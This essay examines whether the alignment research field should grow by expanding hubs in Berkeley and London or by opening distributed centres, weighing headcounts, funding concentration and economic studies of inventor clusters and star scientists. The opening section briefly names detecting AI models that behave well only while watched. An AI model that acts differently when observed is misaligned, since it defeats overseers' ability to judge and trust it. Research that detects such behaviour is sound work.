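# Concentrated hubs versus distributed networks for growing the alignment research field

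## What would it mean to concentrate or spread the alignment field?

Alignment research is technical research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Researchers try, for example, to work out what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and to detect models that behave well only while someone is watching. Many sources include this work in "AI safety", a broader term that also covers policy, advocacy and protection against misuse. The field is small, and a large share of its researchers work in or near San Francisco, Berkeley and London.

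Funders, training programmes and individual researchers all have to decide where alignment work happens. A funder with a million pounds can pay for more office space in Berkeley or a first office in Seattle. A training programme has to choose a city for its fellows. An engineer in Atlanta with a mortgage and two children has to decide whether changing fields is worth moving across the country. These decisions now involve a fast-growing number of people. AI safety research fellowships were on course to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, roughly double the number of people who worked full time in the whole field in 2025.

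Some people who fund and build the field want to expand its existing hubs. A hub is a city, or an institution or shared office within one, where many researchers in the same field work near each other. Others want something closer to a distributed network, where researchers in many places keep in touch through joint projects, visits, conferences and the internet.

### Where the field is now

In September 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on the non-technical side. These are rough estimates, made by listing organisations and guessing from their websites how many of the staff work on safety. They cover only places that call themselves AI safety organisations, so they leave out a professor who studies how to trick image classifiers but never uses the word "safety". Many Chinese groups are also missing. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was counted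 as having ten people, but a member of the centre put the right figure nearer 18. An earlier count for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, which would mean that the field nearly tripled in three years, but some of this growth isn't real, because each update also adds people who had already been in the field for years.

For a newer count, a contractor for MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, spent several weeks of spring 2026 trying to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its headcount and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), the contractor's informal notes on the work, shows why nobody has a clean figure. One funder held senior positions at four organisations. A scholarship programme devoted perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort to AI risk, and it seemed odd to count a fifth of it as part of the field. The contractor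 was not included in any organisation's headcount. MATS was expected to publish the results later in 2026, but as of early December none seem to have come out.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the field by city. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the field's best-known map, sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories rather than by location. Addresses give a rough picture. Of the ten largest technical teams in the 2025 count, six have their main base in the San Francisco Bay Area: the AI company Anthropic, the model-testing group METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, MATS, Stanford's Center for AI Safety, and the staff of Constellation, a shared research centre. Three more started in London: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The tenth, Apart Research, works mostly online. The other nine have about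 260 people, or about 40 per cent of the technical total. Grouping teams by head office is imprecise because Google DeepMind also has safety researchers in California and MATS also trains people in London.

Shared offices matter more in this field than in most, because so many of its organisations have fewer than ten staff. Constellation offers funded visits of three to six months for full-time safety researchers, a three-month residency for people in support and organising roles, and office space for new organisations. It fills five floors of a building in downtown Berkeley, according to its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*. Another of its advertisements, *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, says over 250 people use the space each week, while *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist* gives 200 to 400 a day. Both figures could be right if the same people come in every day,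 or the centre may have grown between the two advertisements. Not all of these people do technical research, but even 200 is large compared with a worldwide technical workforce of about 600.

London's counterpart, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), opened in September 2023, according to *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. Its tenants include Apollo Research, the AI start-up Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and several training programmes and independent researchers. San Francisco has another shared space, Mox. AI companies are also expanding in both cities. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both growing in London and taking record amounts of office space (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*), though not all of that space will go to safety staff.

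Outside these centres, much of the policy work happens in Oxford and Washington, and there are smaller groups in Boston, Cambridge, New York, Toronto and Singapore. Advocates of new centres point to cities with plenty of technical talent and no AI safety hub, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Atlanta and Montreal. Montreal's inclusion is odd because it is home to Mila, an academic institute that came second to MATS in a tally of organisations that led safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, though the tally was lenient in crediting Mila. The city had researchers but lacked a shared office for the AI safety community.

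The same tally also shows, however, that safety research is much less concentrated than the community that rents desks at Constellation and LISA. At two of those conferences, ICLR and ICML, an automated classifier found 999 safety papers in 2026. Of the 954 whose full text could be retrieved, only 150 had a visible tie to a known safety organisation or funder. The search missed some ties, and the classifier used a broad definition of safety, but the gap is too large for these to account for all of it. People who publish at conferences on robustness or interpretability work in universities all over the world.

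American universities and companies lead AI safety research, and Chinese institutions are less prominent in it than in other branches of AI, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which analyses publication data and also covers topics such as algorithmic fairness. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and that most of the research groups are in universities.

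### Four things that "concentrated" can mean

People who argue that the alignment field is too concentrated, or not concentrated enough, often conflate kinds of concentration that can occur separately. Researchers can live in the same city. They can work for the same institution, or just work in its building. They can belong to the same social and intellectual network, knowing each other, reading the same forum and training under the same mentors. They can also depend on the same source of money.

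LISA made the field less concentrated by the first two meanings, because it added an institution and a shared office five thousand miles from Berkeley, but it changed the network much less. MATS, which is based in Berkeley, runs part of its training in LISA's rooms. LISA announced itself on LessWrong, a web forum run from Berkeley where much of the field reads and debates. Its six trustees, listed in the Charity Commission's public register as *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, include Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, another Berkeley research organisation. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA in 2025, after earlier support in 2024; Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI* reproduces the notice. LISA should therefore be more useful to a funder who wants to guard against an earthquake in California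 than to a funder who worries that everyone in the field is close to the same few people.

Organisations can also be concentrated in one city without depending on the same funder. London has a government institute funded by taxes, a company laboratory funded by Google's revenue, and a charity funded by donations. They share a labour market, but no one funder's decision could close all three.

Money is probably the most concentrated of the four, at least outside companies and governments. Coefficient Giving likely supplies well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety. It appears 120 times, under its old name, in the acknowledgements of the conference papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears ten times. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in the field for a living. Adding funders might help less than it seems to, because different donors' wealth may depend on the same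 industry (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation have their wealth in AI, and Chen suspects that the two best-known individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, do too. One of the people Chen consulted thought it at least 10 per cent likely that the value of the leading companies would fall by 80 per cent within two years. If that happened, even donors with very different views could all become poorer at the same time.

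The four are not independent, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, started in Atlanta, and the charity evaluator GiveWell started in New York. Both moved to the Bay Area, by some accounts to be nearer their funders. Money drew people to a place, they formed a network there, and the network then attracted more people.

### The two cases

People who favour hubs start from the fact that the field has many eager juniors but few senior researchers able to supervise them, which hiring managers name as their main constraint. If the senior researchers were scattered over ten cities, most juniors would never sit near one, but in a shared building a newcomer could have lunch with half a dozen. Constellation's *Operations Generalist* argues that a shared workspace, unlike a conference, is permanent, so people who meet there have time to build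 trust and then work together. The Bay Area also has most of the companies that build the most capable models, which makes it the obvious place to influence them or recruit from them.

Getting everyone to move at once is also difficult. A hub is valuable because other people are there, whatever first brought them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once considered moving to Bellingham, a cheaper city in Washington State, but gave up the idea, by one account because it could not do without the community around it. A new centre has a related problem, because nobody wants to work in an empty office and it is hard to justify opening one until there are people to fill it. The few people able to start a centre well could be doing other important work. If it succeeds, it may do so by drawing away people who would have done better work in Berkeley.

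Some people who would be good at alignment research cannot move to California. Advocates of spreading the field argue that a local office could give them colleagues, a first job, or a place to found an organisation. It could also house people who already work remotely for an employer elsewhere and would get more done in company. Advocates add that people who see only each other come to think alike. They point out that the British and Californian communities have already developed different priorities, and argue that both do better work because they have to answer each other. Some also argue that one person who takes AI risk seriously may change more in a city with no others than the five-hundredth does in Berkeley. On this view, the existing hubs can stay as they are, but the next few hundred people should have more places to go.

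Both sides could accept most of each other's facts. A good deal of the dispute comes down to two quantities, and a little arithmetic helps to show which. Suppose that a person at the new centre produces a fraction *r* of what the same person would produce in a hub, and that a fraction *d* of the centre's people would otherwise have worked in a hub, while the rest would not have done alignment research at all. Each person at the centre then yields *r* on average, at the price of the *d* that the hub would have had. The net gain per person is

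*r* − *d*.

If people at the centre are 80 per cent as productive as in a hub, and 30 per cent of them would have gone to one anyway, the field gains half a hub researcher's output for each person there. If the centre mostly draws people who would otherwise have gone to Berkeley, with *d* at 90 per cent, the field loses output. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the centre, any effect on those who remain in the hub, and the value of different ideas or of having a spare hub when one fails. Advocates of spreading the field would fairly say that these omissions include some of the best reasons for doing so.

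### How to tell whether a place makes people productive

Nobody has measured *r* for alignment research. The evidence comes from studies of inventors, biologists, mathematicians and office workers, and much of it depends on a few methods for telling cause from coincidence.

They are necessary because of sorting, the tendency of already productive people to move to the same places. Constellation believes that it hosts the "strongest and highest-output network of AI safety researchers in the world". Even if it does, this would not show that working there makes anyone more productive, because getting in is hard. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The people writing good papers in Berkeley might also have written good papers in Leeds.

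One way to get around sorting is to use a natural experiment, where an outside event changes who works near whom for reasons unrelated to how good they are. For example, a burst pipe might flood one floor of a shared office, and the manager might move the displaced teams to whatever desks are free. Some teams would end up near people working on the same problem, and others would not. No one chose the seats, so if the first group publishes more over the next year, their neighbours are the likely reason. Comparing displaced teams only with each other also accounts for the disruption, since the flood affected them all. The results after one year may still be a poor guide to the effects of working near chosen colleagues for ten years.

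A movers design follows the same people as they change workplace. Imagine that researchers in Berkeley publish four papers a year on average and researchers in Leeds two. Those who move from Leeds to Berkeley go from three papers to three and a half, and those who move the other way drop from three and a half to three. The place then accounts for half a paper of the two-paper gap, and sorting for the other one and a half. Written as an equation, the method treats each person's output in a given year as

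output = person effect + place effect + chance,

and only people who move make it possible to pull the first two apart. The weak point is timing. Researchers often get the offer from Berkeley just as their careers take off, and the extra half paper may have been on its way regardless. A careful study therefore checks whether output was already climbing before the move.

An instrumental variable is something that makes some people more likely to work in a place, more or less at random, and affects their work in no other way. Suppose that a shared office has more good applicants than desks and holds a lottery. Some winners never turn up, and some losers get a desk anyway. Comparing people with and without desks would bring sorting back, so the researcher compares all winners with all losers, whether or not they took a desk. If 80 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers end up at a desk,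 winning raised the chance of having one by 60 percentage points. If winners also publish 0.3 more papers a year than losers, the effect of a desk is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or half a paper a year. This is the effect for people whose desk depended on the draw, and it might be different for someone who would have got in regardless. The method also fails if winning brings anything else that affects people's work. For example, if winners also receive a stipend, the extra half paper may be due to the stipend.

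The answer can be expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a one per cent change in something else. Here that is usually cluster size, the number of researchers or inventors of one field in one city. An elasticity may reflect only a correlation, so its reliability depends on the method used to estimate it. If the elasticity were 0.05, to take an illustrative value, a cluster 10 per cent larger would have about 0.5 per cent more output per person. A cluster ten times as large would have 10^0.05 = 1.12 times the output per person, or 12 per cent more. Someone in a new centre of 20 people would then produce 1 ÷ 1.12, or about 89 per cent, of what they would in a hub of 200. With *r* at 89 per cent, the new centre would add to the field's output, before its running costs, unless nearly nine in ten of its people would have gone to the hub anyway. At an elasticity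 of 0.3, *r* would be only 50 per cent, and the centre would reduce the field's output unless at least half of its people would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

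## Do researchers produce more in a larger cluster?

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used American patents to estimate how output per person changes with cluster size, and found an elasticity of 0.0676. At that value, someone in a new centre of 20 people would produce about 86 per cent of what they would in a hub of 200.

Coefficient Giving, the alignment field's largest philanthropic funder, has also relied on Moretti's paper. The foundation makes grants in housing policy too, and the paper was its main evidence on how technology clusters affect innovation. It hired a researcher, Michael Wiebe, to extend the paper slightly, but Wiebe reports in *Moretti replication published in AER* that he found ten errors instead. In 2026 the *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's paper, accepted Wiebe's comment on it.

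### Moretti's estimate

Moretti started with the 4.2 million US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 and later granted. Applicants have to give their home address, so he could follow inventors from city to city. He kept the top tenth by number of patents, 109,846 people, because frequent patenters can be followed for longer, about seven years on average. Each inventor on a four-person patent was credited with a quarter of it, and by this count the inventors averaged 1.08 patents a year. About nine in ten of all the patents came from private firms and only 4 per cent from universities, so the study mainly covers corporate research rather than academic science.

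He divided the country into 179 cities and the patents into five research fields, which makes 895 clusters. The cities are large, and one covers the whole Bay Area from Santa Rosa to San Jose. An inventor's cluster size is the share of the field's inventors that year who were in the same city, not counting the inventor. In 2007, the Bay Area had 26 per cent of all computer science inventors, 867 times as many as the median city, Gainesville, Florida.

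The regression has roughly this form:

log(patents) = α × log(cluster size) + inventor effect + firm effect + other controls + chance.

The inventor effect controls for whatever stays the same about a person, such as talent, and the firm effect does the same for the employer. The other controls account for things like a good year for a whole city or for a type of technology. This leaves the change in a person's output when their cluster grows or shrinks, or when they move to another one. Moretti estimated the elasticity, α, at 0.0676 with a standard error of 0.0139. Chance alone would rarely produce a value so far from zero.

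Doubling the size of a cluster would then raise output per person by about 5 per cent. Clusters differ in size by much more than a factor of two, so the differences in output between them can be larger. Moretti calculates that a computer scientist who moved from Gainesville to Richmond, Virginia, a city at the 75th percentile, would produce 12 per cent more. Taken at face value, the same elasticity implies that a computer scientist would produce 58 per cent more in the Bay Area than in Gainesville.

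Moretti then estimated what would happen if the inventors in each field were spread evenly across all the cities. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would become 23 per cent less productive, and those in Memphis 23 per cent more. These changes don't cancel out, because far more people work in the Bay Area than in Memphis. Overall, the United States would produce about 11 per cent fewer patents a year, with losses ranging from 8 per cent in general engineering to 15 per cent in semiconductors. This result strongly supports the case for hubs, because the exercise changes where inventors work but not how talented they are.

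All of this assumes that larger clusters cause inventors to produce more. The inventor effect controls only for traits that stay constant, and some people may have moved to a larger cluster just as their careers were taking off. A state might also have subsidised its semiconductor firms, which would both attract inventors and pay for more patents. Moretti addressed these worries partly with a case study of Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline shrank the local cluster. His two main answers were an event study of people who moved and an instrumental variable, but both turned out to have serious errors.

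### What went wrong with the causal tests

An event study tracks people's output before and after an event, counting years from when it happened to each person. Suppose Ana and Ben both move to a cluster of 1,000 inventors, Ana from a cluster of 50 and Ben from one of 950. If cluster size matters, Ana's output should rise after the move and Ben's should barely change.

Moretti's event study did not make this comparison. Wiebe (2026), in a comment also called *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, points out that the model used the size of the cluster each person was in, not the change in size that came from moving. Cluster size is the same for Ana and Ben once both have arrived. Wiebe also found an error in the estimate for the year of the move. It should have used cluster size in that year only, but the code used it in every year of the window. The estimate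 therefore also picked up changes in cluster size in years when nobody moved, such as when a local firm hired more people. As a result, it largely repeated the correlation from the main regression and could not test it.

Wiebe redid the study using the change in each person's average cluster size from the five years before a move to the five years after. He found that people whose clusters grew more when they moved did not increase their output more.

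He doesn't take this as proof that cluster size is irrelevant, because some of the moves in the data may never have happened. The patent database gives Fremont, California, three different city codes, so someone who never left Fremont could appear to have moved twice. Moretti's code also stripped "Jr." and "Sr." from names, which merged a Paul H. Hamisch and his namesake into one person. If a father in Rochester and a son in Dallas both patent, their merged record looks like one inventor who keeps moving between the two cities. A move that never happened cannot change anyone's output, so false moves pull the estimate towards zero. If half of the recorded moves were false, and unrelated to anything else, the study would show about half of the true effect, and half of an effect as small as Moretti's would be easy to miss.

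The instrumental variable was meant to deal with causes such as local subsidies. Suppose a company has laboratories in Seattle, Austin and Boston. If it hires in Austin and Boston, it is probably growing in Seattle too, and a Seattle subsidy is unlikely to be the reason it hired elsewhere. Moretti used such companies' growth in other cities to predict how much the local cluster would grow, then checked whether the predicted growth raised local inventors' output.

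Growth here means this year's number minus last year's for the same city. The code subtracted the previous row of the data from the current one without first sorting the rows by city, so the previous row could belong to a different city. If Austin had 500 inventors and the next row showed Boston with 2,000, the code would record growth of 1,500, even if neither city had changed. When Wiebe calculated growth within each city, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

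An effect that is not statistically significant may still be real, as another of Wiebe's corrections illustrates. Moretti had also tested whether changes in a person's output came before or after changes in cluster size, using the five years on either side. His code again treated the previous row as the previous year, so a gap labelled "five years" could be as long as 29 years. When Wiebe kept only inventors with patents in 11 consecutive years, as Moretti had described in his paper, the sample shrank from 56,887 observations to 6,326. The estimates hardly changed, but they became so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

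Wiebe still finds the correlation. Moretti's code gave slightly different data each time it ran, and with a version that always gives the same data, Wiebe gets an elasticity of 0.0588 instead of 0.0676. But the main reasons for thinking the correlation is causal no longer hold, and the causal elasticity could be zero or close to Moretti's figure. Moretti does not seem to have replied in print. He did not answer an email from Wiebe about the event study in 2023, but he later refereed the comment for the journal and, by Wiebe's account, gave useful feedback.

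### More patents, but less cited ones

Moretti also reported that inventors in larger clusters produce better patents, with more citations each. Much of this result came from how his code handled uncited patents. Zero has no logarithm, so the code added 0.00001 before taking logs. On the resulting scale, a patent with no citations scores about −11.5, a patent with one scores 0 and a patent with two scores 0.7, so the first citation adds more than sixteen times as much as the second. Larger clusters do make a patent slightly more likely to be cited at all, and the tiny constant turned this into a large average gain.

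Wiebe used a method that gives each additional citation the same weight, and also corrected a mistake in how the code divided citations among coauthors. With these changes, the sign of the result changed. The elasticity of citations per patent is about −0.077, so patents from a cluster that is 10 per cent larger have about 0.7 per cent fewer citations each. Wiebe suggests that firms in large clusters may file more patents for use in lawsuits. A second measure of quality, based on how much a patent's text resembles later patents and differs from earlier ones, is also negative, but too close to zero to mean much once all the controls are included.

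Total citations still rise with cluster size, but less steeply than the number of patents. By the same method, the elasticity is 0.12 for the number of patents and 0.08 for patents weighted by citations. The same could easily be true of alignment papers. If people in a busy hub write more papers partly because everyone around them is writing papers, a funder who counts papers will overrate the hub.

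Wiebe also found that the elasticity depends on cluster size. Moretti had reported nearly the same value for clusters of every size, but his code forced the four size groups to have the same baseline output. Without this restriction, the elasticity is 0.02 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.14 in the largest. If the quarters are drawn across all fields and years together, it rises from about zero to 0.22.

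These values greatly change Moretti's national estimate. Spreading top inventors evenly would now reduce their patents by 24 or 35 per cent, depending on how one draws the quarters. For inventors of all levels, the reduction would be 22 per cent, or 12 per cent after weighting patents by citations. Wiebe shows that cluster size may have no effect, but that if it does have one, concentration may add two or three times as many patents as Moretti estimated.

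Not everyone would share in the gain. For the 90 per cent of inventors whom Moretti left out of his main sample, the elasticity is −0.035, so they produce slightly less as their cluster grows. This negative relationship is strongest in the smallest clusters, and Wiebe interprets it as crowding out. Crowding out would be worrying for a field with as many newcomers as alignment research. But inventors with few lifetime patents are not necessarily junior, and this estimate is no better evidence of causation than the others.

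### The city or the employer?

Moretti's measure of cluster size includes an inventor's colleagues at the same firm. When Microsoft hires in Seattle, the city's computer-science cluster grows, but so does the number of colleagues a Microsoft engineer can talk to. The firm effect does not control for this growth because it captures only what stays constant about a firm. The apparent benefit of working in a large city could therefore be a benefit of working in a large research team.

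*Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities* (Jin, Kermani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The researchers linked patents to the job histories of more than 500,000 inventors. These histories include years when an inventor had a job but no patent, which Moretti's data lacked. When Jin and colleagues ran Moretti's regression on their data, they got an elasticity of 0.096, so the correlation appears in another dataset too.

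Jin and colleagues then counted the inventors at a person's own firm separately from those at other firms in the same city. When a firm had 10 per cent more inventors, an individual's output, weighted by citations, was 2.2 per cent higher. Colleagues in the same research field accounted for this gain, while colleagues in other fields made no measurable difference. The number of inventors elsewhere in the city had no clear effect once they took into account which firm each person worked for, although it had seemed to help before that adjustment. Converted to an elasticity, the adjusted estimate is about −0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.05, which allows for a small benefit but excludes Moretti's 0.0676.

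A firm may hire more inventors because it has just had a good idea, which would explain both the hiring and the patents. To guard against this, Jin and colleagues tracked how many graduates became inventors at the universities where each firm usually recruits. When a larger share of a programme's graduates become inventors, firms with ties to that programme end up with more of them. The researchers counted only graduates who went to work in other industries, so that booms in the firm's own industry would not affect the result. This method gives an estimate more than twice as large as the simple one.

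Jin and colleagues presented these results as conference slides in July 2026, and they could match only a third of inventors to a job history. Still, theirs is the most direct test of whether an inventor's city or employer matters more, and the results favour the employer. They attribute most of the apparent benefit of cities to sorting, meaning that more productive inventors and firms tend to locate in larger cities.

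It is hard to say what this means for Constellation or LISA, where many small organisations share a building. Researchers there may treat people from the other organisations as colleagues, or may know them about as well as a Microsoft engineer knows the staff of a start-up across town. If they treat each other as colleagues, a shared office could have the benefits of a large firm.

### Scientists who change institution

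Academic science resembles alignment research more than corporate patenting does, and there too the institution seems to matter more than the city. In *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2025) used a movers design to study nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. They measured output by citation-weighted publications in leading journals.

They attribute 50 to 60 per cent of the variation to the institution. On that estimate, a scientist who moved to a place where people were 20 per cent more productive would become 10 to 12 per cent more productive. Reading such an estimate as a share of the variation requires some assumptions, and *When Is the Mover-Design Event Study Coefficient a Place-Effect Share?* (Moghani, 2026) examines when they hold. Prestige could also inflate the share. If editors favour a manuscript from Harvard over the same manuscript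 from a less famous university, moving to Harvard would help a scientist publish without improving the science.

The presence of star researchers accounted for about two thirds of the institutional effect. A scientist's output also rose with the institution's total output and funding, but not with the size of the local research cluster. In a July 2025 version, *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu similarly reported that the effect of an institution was no larger for people who moved to larger agglomerations.

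Several of these figures have changed a good deal since the draft of November 2024, Chandra and Xu (2024), in *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery*:

| | November 2024 draft | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Variation due to the institution | 40 to 50 per cent | 50 to 60 per cent |
| Part of this due to stars | 20 to 25 per cent | about two thirds |
| Moving up compared with moving down | the gain is larger than the loss | gain and loss are symmetric |
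| Role of research funding | small | output responds to it |
| Role of the surrounding city | none found | none found |

The share due to stars roughly tripled between versions, so neither figure is a sound basis for a plan. The change in the third row could matter to training programmes, many of which bring people to Berkeley or London for a few months and then send some of them home. If moving up helps more than moving down hurts, as in the 2024 draft, people can take part of the benefit home, but if gain and loss are equal, the benefit ends when they leave. However, neither version covers short visits, and a scientist who takes a job at a weaker university is in a different position from a fellow who returns to Leeds with new contacts.

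The finding about cities has held up in every version. In the 2024 draft, highly productive scientists at other institutions in the same city had little influence on a scientist's output. Chandra and Xu concluded that a single institution in a smaller place can make an important contribution to fundamental science. This is more encouraging for people who want to start a strong alignment centre in Atlanta or Montreal than for people who want to open six small offices.

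Chandra and Xu's model also favours concentration, though of talent more than of numbers, because the effects of person and institution multiply. If an excellent institution raises everyone's output by half, someone who would otherwise write ten good papers writes five more, while someone who would write two writes one more. Total output is therefore highest when the strongest scientists work at the best institutions. To some extent they already do, as the correlation of 0.3 between the two effects shows. By this logic, a funder should be more reluctant to move a leading alignment researcher out of a strong institution than to house a newcomer elsewhere. But if an institution is good mainly because of its leading researchers, one who moves will take some of the benefit along.

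The share due to place also depends on the kind of output. In *The Wandering Scholars*, Lerner, Manley and colleagues (2025) asked why some universities turn so much more of their research into commercial products than others. The reason could be the faculty, the university's rules on patents and licences, or a location in a technology cluster. They measured output by how often patents cite a university's research. According to Chandra and Xu's summary of an earlier version, they also followed scientists who moved, and traced about a fifth of the differences between universities to the university itself. Chandra and Xu think this estimate may be too low, because basic research can take decades to reach a patent and often gets there indirectly. If the estimate is right, place matters much less for commercial use of research than for publication in leading journals. Alignment researchers want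 AI companies to adopt their methods, so they should care about commercial use as well as publication.

Life scientists also share microscopes, freezers and laboratory animals, whereas many alignment researchers need little more than a computer and access to a model. Economists may be a better comparison in this respect. In *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?*, Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied economics and finance professors over three decades. Working at a top-25 university raised their output in the 1970s, but the effect shrank in the 1980s and had disappeared by the 1990s. Kim, Morse and Zingales attribute this to physical access to productive colleagues becoming less important.

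Chandra and Xu looked for the same decline among life scientists and did not find it, although working with people at other institutions has become much easier. Both results could be right if biologists are tied to a place by equipment and bench skills and economists are not. Alignment researchers use much the same equipment as economists, but their field is young and has few textbooks, so newcomers may have more to learn from colleagues in the same office.

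### One hub or six

A small calculation shows how much depends on the elasticity. Suppose that there are 600 alignment researchers, about the size of the technical field in 2025, and that output per person is proportional to cluster size to the power 0.0676. If they split into six hubs of 100, each person's output, compared with what it would be in one hub of 600, is

(100 ÷ 600)^0.0676 = 0.886.

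The six hubs together would produce 11.4 per cent less. The field could make up the loss by adding people. If *N* researchers work in six equal hubs, their total output is *N* × (*N* ÷ 6)^0.0676, and setting this equal to the output of the single hub gives

*N* = 600 × 6^(0.0676 ÷ 1.0676) ≈ 672.

So if having six hubs brought in 72 people who would not otherwise have joined the field, and they were as good as the rest, the field would lose no output. If the elasticity is zero, which Wiebe's corrected tests do not rule out, 600 people would be enough. If it is 0.14, as Wiebe found for the largest clusters, six hubs would produce 23 per cent less, and the field would need about 751 people to make up the difference.

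A realistic choice is whether 100 new researchers should join a hub of 300 or start their own centre. Moretti's elasticity implies that the field's total output would be 3.7 per cent lower if they started their own. The new centre would need about 115 people to add as much output as 100 would by joining the hub, so it would break even if it also recruited about 15 people from outside the field.

Like the earlier formula *r* − *d*, the calculation leaves out running costs, the value of different ideas and the risk of losing a hub. It assumes that all researchers are equally good, that all hubs are equally well run, and that people in different hubs don't help each other. The elasticity also comes from data on inventors in large industries, and nobody knows whether it holds for a field of a few hundred people.

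It also assumes that the size of the city is what matters, although the studies of employers and institutions suggest that the size of the organisation matters more. If Jin and colleagues are right, 600 researchers would produce more in six cities with one organisation of 100 each than in one city with 60 organisations of ten.

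## What do star researchers do for those around them?

Chandra and Xu attribute about two thirds of an institution's effect on its scientists to the stars who work there. But institutions with stars also tend to have money, strong students and a famous name, and it is hard to separate the effects of these from what the stars do for their colleagues by comparing institutions. So some economists have studied what happens when a star suddenly leaves or arrives.

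### When a star dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied life scientists who had lost a famous coauthor. They began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, who qualified through large grants, many citations, patents, or prizes and honours. From this list they picked those who died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. Using the cause of death, which most obituaries give, they excluded 136 people whose colleagues might have expected their deaths. The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57. They left behind 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, about 47 each.

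A scientist's output changes with age, so comparing coauthors' output before and after a star's death would not isolate the effect of the death. Azoulay and colleagues therefore matched nearly every coauthor with another scientist who had a similar record and had worked about as much with a star of similar standing who was still alive. They calculated the effect of the death as the change in the coauthors' output minus the change in their counterparts' output. They measured output by the number of papers, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

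By this measure, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 per cent. Part of the loss was papers they would have written with the star, but their other work also fell, by about 5 per cent. The decline took three or four years to show clearly, and the coauthors never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues suggest the delay arose because people could keep working for a while with the star's last ideas and with grants not yet up for renewal. The break-up of working teams cannot explain much of the decline, because the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death.

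A loss of 8 per cent is small for one person, but across 47 coauthors it adds up to the output of nearly four of them. Only about 12 per cent of the coauthors, or six people on average, worked at the star's own institution, so most of the measured loss fell elsewhere.

The six also seem to have lost no more than the 41. In the working paper of the same name (2008, revised in 2009), coauthors at the star's institution lost 4.9 per cent and those elsewhere lost 8.8 per cent. The difference could easily be chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 per cent worse for the local coauthors to about 13 per cent better.

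Similarity of subject seems to have mattered more. Azoulay and colleagues measured it by how many of the keywords on a coauthor's papers also appeared on the star's, leaving out their joint papers. The quarter of coauthors closest to the star in subject lost about 17 per cent, and the rest lost 6.5 per cent. The text of the working paper gives the figure for the closest quarter as 12.2 per cent, which looks like a slip. The coefficient in the table, −0.115, implies an extra loss of 1 − e^−0.115, or 10.9 per cent, on top of what everyone else lost. Dropping the minus sign gives 12.2. The estimate of the extra loss is rather uncertain, since zero lies right at the edge of its 95 per cent interval.

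Azoulay and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result for institutions. When a star dies, a coauthor in the same medical school loses the star's ideas and may also lose an ally in competing for laboratory space. But the school may offset some of this, for example by hiring a replacement. The estimate combines these effects. If schools do a lot to offset the loss, working near a star could be more valuable than the estimate suggests.

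The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas, rather than a friend who steered grants towards them. Azoulay and colleagues found that coauthors did not lose more when the star had sat on the panels that award federal health grants, or had close ties to people who did. The size of the star's own grants also made little difference. Coauthors of the most heavily cited stars lost about 11 per cent and the others about 3 per cent, though this difference is only marginally significant. People who had only ever shared the middle of a long author list with the star, where life scientists usually put those who had least to do with the work, lost nothing, which suggests that coauthors needed some real contact with the star to draw on those ideas.

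### Colleagues who never wrote a paper together

That study included only people who had published with the star. It left out anyone who ate lunch with the star every day but never wrote a paper with them, and much of the case for a shared office depends on how such people benefit.

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the Nazi purge of German universities to study how researchers affect their colleagues. In April 1933, the new government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, 13.6 per cent of physicists, 13.1 per cent of chemists and 18.3 per cent of mathematicians had lost their posts, according to a 2009 draft of the study. Those dismissed included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, and on average they had published more than those who stayed. Some departments lost over half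 of their researchers while others at the same university lost none, and most of the posts were still empty years later.

Waldinger followed the scientists who stayed, from 1925 to 1938, and used the dismissals as an instrumental variable for the number and quality of their colleagues. If good colleagues make people more productive, scientists in departments that lost many colleagues should have fallen behind those in departments that lost none. Waldinger found no sign of this, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism or only the very best colleagues.

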